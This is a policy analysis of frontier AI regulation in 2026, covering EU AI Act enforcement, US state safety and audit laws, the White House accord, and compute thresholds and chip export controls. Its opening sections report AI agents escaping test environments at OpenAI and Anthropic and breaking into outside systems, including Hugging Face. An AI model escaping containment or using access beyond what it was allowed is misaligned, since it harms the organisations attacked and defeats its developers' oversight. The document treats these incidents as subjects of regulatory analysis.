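The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose the fines in the table, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office usually starts by asking for documents and can evaluate the model itself if these are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

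The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

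By then, the Commission had a more specific accident to ask about. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

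Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents in October as the first real test of the rules. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing, which reporting deadlines cannot fix.

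The Commission had received the companies' replies by 24 November, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it had imposed no penalty. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, it had asked questions and issued warnings but had not ordered a recall or imposed a fine.

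*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to these accidents. Some think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers systemic risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale. If the companies contest this in court, a ruling may take years.

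The first public dispute over California's SB 53 came in February 2026. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. When a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the outcome of a case can depend on how clearly the developer wrote it, so a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one.

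The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Wiener considers a mistake. This is probably because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or physical injury. The agents broke into computers, and nobody was physically hurt.

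California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators the details.

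OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If California wins, companies' public safety statements could become enforceable through ordinary consumer law, even in states without frontier AI laws. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully or publish fewer of them.

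### Did the law follow the companies?

The simplest explanation is that companies developed a practice and legislators made it compulsory. The findings at the start of SB 53 support this, as does the freedom the law gives developers over the content of their frameworks. Amodei's description of his company's policy as a prototype also fits. However, some of the same companies resisted the laws. OpenAI opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company may be happy to write a framework but not want a state to punish it for breaking one.

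Perhaps the companies published frameworks because they expected laws. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for makers of large models. Seven of the companies made voluntary promises on AI safety to the White House in July, and Anthropic's policy appeared in September. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November. The frameworks that appeared just before the Paris summit are the clearest example, since governments had helped to set the deadline. This does not show what Anthropic would have done without the prospect of regulation, and its managers may have had both safety and political reasons.

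A third possibility is spurious diffusion, with companies and legislators both reacting to the same events. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and both alarmed many people inside and outside the industry. The reactions to the Hugging Face attack seem to fit this explanation even better. Within four months, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53, the Commission questioned the companies and California sued. They did not need to copy one another, because they had all seen the same accident. But the attack happened after SB 53 and the RAISE Act had become law, so it can explain only the later demands for enforcement and amendment.

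The dates suggest that public alarm and advocacy groups explain much of why California legislated, and that company practice explains much of what the law contains. Wiener introduced SB 1047 when only two companies had frameworks, so the wish to regulate did not depend on a settled industry practice. That practice then made a law requiring frameworks easier to pass, because developers could hardly call it impossible to write a document they had already published.

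In August 2026, OpenAI reversed its position and asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget dates OpenAI's earlier opposition to 2024, but the bill OpenAI fought that year was SB 1047, and SB 53 did not exist until January 2025. The requirement would fill the gap that the attack had exposed. It could also spare OpenAI from being the only company to pay for such monitoring. OpenAI said it hoped state laws would become the blueprint for a national standard.

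### How European rules might reach other countries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to shape conduct abroad without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in a large, rich market has to meet that market's rules. If applying the strictest rules everywhere costs less than making separate versions for other markets, the company does so. It may then ask its own government for similar rules, so that competitors at home bear the same costs. Bradford calls the change in company conduct the de facto effect and the change in foreign law the de jure effect.

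How much European rules affect a company's conduct elsewhere depends on whether the company can treat Europe separately. A developer can release a model in America and hold it back in Europe, or switch off a feature for European users. But it normally trains the model only once and does much of the testing before deciding where to sell it. European rules should therefore have more influence abroad on testing and security than on release. That influence would grow if courts read Article 55 broadly enough to cover accidents during development in California.

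Evidence for AI is still thin. Several American developers signed the European code, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before the code existed, so their signatures may show only that Europe asked for what they were already doing. A better test is a duty that companies had not already accepted, such as publishing a summary of training content. A year after that duty began, more than 30 companies had not published a detailed summary. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has also declined to say which model versions are available in the EU, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Europeans get the same product as everyone else.

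The AI Act inspired a bill in Brazil, as Gasser reported, but New York took its text from California. California's influence on AI companies depends less on the size of its market than on its ability to sue the developers based there. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for AI governance around the world. This is plausible because people everywhere use California developers' models.

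American politics may also limit the Brussels effect. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The most demanding European duties also rest largely on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Virkkunen is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, so the EU is evidently not relying on its market alone to spread its rules.

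## Outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies

Regulators learn about frontier AI mostly from documents that the developers write themselves. Private auditors could check those documents, much as accountants check a company's books. In one arrangement that could plausibly become dominant, the state licenses these auditors and requires every frontier developer to hire one. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring audits starting in 2028, California had passed two laws on who may work as an AI auditor, and six companies had promised audits in an accord with the White House. No American law yet required a frontier developer to let an auditor in.

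### What an auditor does

Financial auditing is only an analogy, but it helps show which details matter. American states license accountants. The board of a listed company chooses an accounting firm, and the company pays the fee. The firm's staff examine the company's records, question its employees and publish an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A bad opinion may frighten lenders and investors or attract the regulator's attention, but it carries no fine. Licences alone did not keep auditors honest. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

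Accountants check a company's books against standards written outside the company, whereas an AI auditor would, for now, mostly check a developer's conduct against the developer's own safety framework. An evaluator tests a model, for example to see whether it can break into a computer network, while an auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a credible assessment needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

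### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act generally follows the California and New York laws, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. The provisions Illinois copied are therefore weak evidence of a growing consensus, but the audit requirement was a separate decision. California's legislature had considered requiring annual audits from 2030 but dropped the idea, while Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

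The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers above the computation and revenue limits used in California's SB 53 to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the limits if that is later.

The developer chooses the auditor, and the state does not license auditors. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

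The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The act does not mention tests of the model itself, so an auditor who doubts a safety claim may have to argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If these officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still withhold passages to protect trade secrets or security, so the officials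 who enforce the act may know less about the findings than the developer does.

A bad report has no automatic consequence, and neither the auditor nor the state can halt a model because of what the audit finds. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit, for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one, though it would get bad publicity.

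The audit also covers only the section of the act on frameworks, public reports and misleading statements. The duty to report an incident within 72 hours is in another section, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

No audit under SB 315 had taken place by December 2026. The act's first requirement with a set date begins on 1 January 2027. From then, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the administrative costs before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, creating a small register of frontier developers. The register will record who they are and who owns them, but not which models they plan to train.

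Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from asking companies to describe their safety processes to asking them to show that those processes work. It compares the act's audit to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The evidence for such a shift in frontier AI law is still thin, because Illinois is only one state out of three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

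### The case for private governance

In Illinois, the state is in charge of the rules and auditors check compliance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger role for private bodies. The government would authorise and oversee several of them, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one and would be certified if it met a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of its models.

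Ball mainly argues that AI changes too fast for a conventional regulator. He points to legal thresholds based on the size of a model's training run. Developers later found that further training after the main run could greatly improve a model, and many thresholds would have missed the resulting models even though they were clearly at the frontier. He would rather regulate the company as a whole, including its internal use of models and its research practices. Private bodies could also try several approaches at once, so nobody would have to know in advance which is best.

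He adds that a private certifier could be the intermediary developers need to share what they learn about safety. Sharing could save them effort, but competitors that exchange information directly risk breaking antitrust law.

Developers would join for the liability protection, which is also the riskiest part of the plan. If a certifier is careless, the victims of a misused model lose their claim against the developer and gain little in return. Competition between certifiers could make this worse, because a developer may prefer the least demanding one. Ball recognises this danger and includes safeguards against it. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would probably not have helped OpenAI with claims about agents that escaped during the company's own tests.

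### California licenses auditors whom nobody has to hire

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill close to Ball's plan, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), in the California legislature in February 2025, two months before Ball's paper. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. The paper and the bill therefore should not count as two independent endorsements of private governance.

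The bill became much weaker before it was signed into law. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the 2025 version could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2026 version would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and advanced safety standards. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the protection nor the commission. It also places no obligations on developers, which may help explain why the Senate approved the final amendments by 37 votes to none.

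GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when they should lose that status. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. The audited company may pay the auditor market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

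SB 813 makes it voluntary for developers to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a much weaker incentive than Ball proposed, so developers may have little reason to volunteer unless customers or insurers insist.

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), at the same time. According to the official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. State-licensed accountants will be exempt from some requirements.

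California is thus preparing to license auditors, although no frontier developer has to hire one. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but has no licensing system for them. The two systems could work together, because SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, and an Illinois developer could choose an auditor that California has approved. But the first Illinois audits are due to begin a year before the deadline for California's registry, and neither state has made its system depend on the other's.

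### Evaluators in the building and an accord at the White House

An annual auditor arrives after most of the important decisions have been made, whereas an evaluator embedded in the company could, with enough access, see problems during training or testing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

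The July attack on Hugging Face shows why having outside evaluators inside AI companies could be valuable, since the agents escaped from a test and no customer was involved. But evaluators who depend on a company for their desks and access may become reluctant to offend it. The two pledges had no legal force in December 2026, and they become precursors only when evaluators are at work. The best evidence of that would be published terms of access, or a finding that the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

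Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
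4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a new law and does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Five weeks after the signing, Desai still saw no definition of who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

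| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody; the developer chooses | The state | Nobody; the company chooses |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the audited company | Presumably the company |
| Who receives the findings | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |
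| After a bad report | The attorney general may sue if the developer broke the act | No set consequence for the developer | The committee ensures a remedy |
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028, registry by 2029 | Signed, but voluntary |

Auditors already sell related services. Desai mentions one offered jointly by the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC. The service combines an ordinary audit of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is a working example of AI assurance, but it isn't designed to check whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework.

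### Do paid auditors become lenient?

In all of these arrangements, the audited company can usually choose and pay its auditor. Farmers likewise pay the private bodies that certify their food as organic. An auditor who wants to keep a client may avoid upsetting it.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with several hundred of these factories. Some continued to choose and pay their own auditors, as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

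Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed to the improvement.

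The Gujarat results suggest that banning fees that depend on what the audit finds, as Illinois and California have both done, is not enough. A developer can still put pressure on its auditor because it can hire a different one the next year. This pressure may be stronger in frontier AI, where there are few possible clients and losing one could cost a specialist auditor much of its income. Neither Illinois nor California plans to assign auditors or pay them from a common fund.

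Checking the auditors will also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure a chimney's emissions again. Few people have the skills and access to repeat an audit of a frontier developer's internal controls. California's power to investigate auditors partly addresses this problem, and government testing institutes could also check some technical claims.

Auditors may also hope for a job with the company they audit. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to AB 1405 meant to restrict this. Drafts barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The digest of the final version mentions neither ban. It says only that auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, or have interests or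 relationships likely to impair their independence.

### Preparing a law or replacing one

A voluntary arrangement can block a stronger one or lead to it, and the White House accord is a good test case because its text allows either reading. It says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering making the accord legally binding. If the accord is a step toward law, the companies are trying out audits that Congress will later require, much as their safety frameworks came before California's SB 53.

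On the other reading, the accord gives Congress a reason to do nothing or to override the states. An earlier White House framework would override state AI laws without creating new regulators. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as proposed but not enacted. If Congress followed that plan and left audits to the accord, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

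The sentence about codifying the steps is only weak evidence that the accord will lead to a law rather than replace one, because the signatories give up nothing by including it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a sentence would appear in 80% of the cases where the accord leads to a law and 60% of the cases where it replaces one. Someone who began at 50% would then put the chance that it leads to a law at 57%. A signatory lobbying for a federal bill with compulsory audits would be much stronger evidence. If that happened in 40% of the cases where the accord leads to a law and 8% of the cases where it replaces one, it would raise the chance to 83%, again starting from 50%.

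The wording of any federal law that overrides state laws will matter more than speeches about the accord. Under Illinois's SB 315, developers may follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A federal law that meets this condition would support the view that the accord prepared the way for a legal duty, while one that overrides SB 315 and mentions only voluntary audits would support the opposite view.

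Researchers can also watch who writes the standards for auditors. If the companies set them in their own meetings and a federal agency never adopts them, the accord is more likely to remain a substitute. A signatory that cites the accord as a reason for Illinois to delay or weaken its audits would be using the accord to block a law.

The quality of voluntary audits is a less reliable guide to whether audits will become compulsory. Good audits would show legislators that a legal requirement is workable, but could also persuade them that it is unnecessary. A public failure, such as a favourable audit shortly before a serious accident, might do more to bring about a compulsory system with licensed auditors.

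## Compute thresholds and chip export controls

An auditor can examine a frontier developer only if the developer or a law allows it. A government could also control advanced AI from outside the company, through the chips developers need to train models. Under a full system, an authority would know where the advanced chips are and which large training runs they perform, and it could refuse a run. By December 2026, the United States was refusing some chip sales, and several laws imposed duties on developers based on the size of their training runs. No American or European law required a developer to get permission before training a model.

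### Why hardware might serve

Supporters call this approach compute governance, "compute" meaning computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that chips are easier to control than software. Training a large model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips, which is harder to do with a trained model because anyone who obtains one can copy it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. There are also only a few companies that design the best chips or build the machines that print them.

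A chip cluster's speed is measured in operations per second, and a training run's size is its total number of operations. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations at full speed. An authority that knows where the chips are can therefore work out how large a run they could perform. It would need the operator's records or some other check to learn whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

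### A threshold that outlived its order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, companies also had to report any computing cluster they hosted that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough networking. The order did not give officials the power to refuse a training run. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirements.

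By then, California's legislators had already borrowed the number for SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the order's own phrase. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom consulted after the veto, cited the order's threshold as a noteworthy example five months after the order was revoked. SB 53 used the phrase again later that year, and New York and Illinois then took the figure from California. As early as July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 as a standard for additional scrutiny.

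The threshold thus outlived both the order and a vetoed bill, but the duty to report large clusters did not. The state laws use the threshold to decide which developers must publish frameworks and report incidents, so a researcher who searched only for "10^26" would overestimate how much of the order survives. A register of clusters is harder to copy into another law than a number is, because it needs officials to receive the reports and a reason for companies to send them.

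The EU AI Act is better evidence of independent support for thresholds than the two state laws that borrowed California's figure, because European legislators chose a different one. They set it at 10^25 training operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model would face the Act's stricter duties but fall below California's threshold.

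All of these laws rely on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undisclosed runs.

Researchers have proposed much more than this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds and would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Three of those four would also license or monitor smaller runs, starting at 10^22 or 10^25 operations. The strictest ban would begin at a hundredth of the size at which California requires a developer to publish anything. No inspector has yet enforced any of these limits.

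### Refusing chips to China

The power to refuse exists mainly in American export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and added to the restrictions a year later. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 too. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) puts the resulting charge to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. A few months later, officials cleared the H20 for sale.

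The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a much broader control, never took effect in practice. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. It remained in the published regulations until November 2026, so reading them alone would have wrongly suggested that a worldwide licensing system was operating.

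In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such export licences with a review of each application. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test the speed and memory of a sample from each shipment, but nobody checks which models the buyer plans to train.

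Within a year, the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia each held back H200 sales to China, the last two after the United States had approved them. By May 2026, the United States had allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the companies had held off after guidance from Beijing. The Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. Nvidia later earned $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping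 them and gave no reason.

### Refusing rented computing power

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American chips.

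BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026, when its rule on remote access took effect. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about twenty other places. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million units is roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

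The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit operations, which are common in training, 12 million units equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years and a run of 10^25 about five months. BIS can therefore deny a Chinese company chips whose combined computing power is far below what an American developer would need to reach California's threshold in a reasonable time.

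The rule also covers installed chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centres already renting out more than the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days. It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to impose the rule. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had supported a bill to expand its powers, which Congress has not passed.

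The bigger limitation of export controls as a possible part of a dominant arrangement is whom they cover. BIS applies them based on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, so a data centre can rent any number of chips to an American developer with a poor safety record. The controls may slow Chinese competitors, but they give nobody the power to block a training run by OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States.

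### Chips that report their location

An export licence is of little use if the recipient passes the chips on. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that authorities believe chips worth billions of dollars have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to one Singaporean company, Megaspeed, which is under investigation and denies wrongdoing.

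One way to locate a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. A delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, as long as the reply comes from that chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the approved version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that owners can move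 chips before an inspection they expect.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions that of course the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

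Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, already a pilot of sorts, collects data from chips in customers' data centres, including their location. When it launched in December 2025, customers could decline to install it, so Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. It covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no penalties for refusing.

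By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

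| Function | Operating in December 2026 | Announced or awaiting a vote | Proposed by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where chips are | BIS licence records; Nvidia's software on over 100,000 chips | Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies; Chip Security Act | Worldwide tracking of chips |
| Knowing about large runs | Developers' own figures | No equivalent | Monitoring or licensing from 10^22 or 10^25 operations |
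| Being able to refuse | US licences for chip exports and large rentals | AI Overwatch Act | Bans on runs above 10^24 to 10^27 operations |

### When computation stops tracking ability

Technical change can weaken a threshold even if the law stays the same. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless.

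The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still the more capable model because OpenAI had put more effort into training after the main run. This is the weakness of thresholds that Ball pointed out. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more computation. The drop also matters less where the law covers the whole company. Under SB 53, a developer that has crossed the threshold once needs a framework even if its next model is smaller.

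Efficiency gains are a harder problem for thresholds because they continually reduce the computation needed for a given ability. The largest training runs have also doubled in size about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more developers at the top, while models with abilities that once required exceeding it can be trained below it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators can revise the threshold, as the European Commission may do without a new vote of the full Parliament. But lowering it to keep up with efficiency would bring in smaller companies and universities. The system would then no longer burden only a few firms once or twice a year, which is one of its main attractions.

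Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it examines attaches its duties to training rather than to this later use of compute. It concludes that thresholds remain useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but cannot govern what happens to a model after training. Most defenders of the thresholds in current law could accept that conclusion, but it is a much bigger concession for anyone who wants hardware control to be the dominant arrangement.

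Developers might eventually split a large run across many small clusters, each below the size that anyone monitors. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies. These measures might work, but each requires more surveillance than the last, and governments that have not yet agreed to count chips may be unwilling to go that far.

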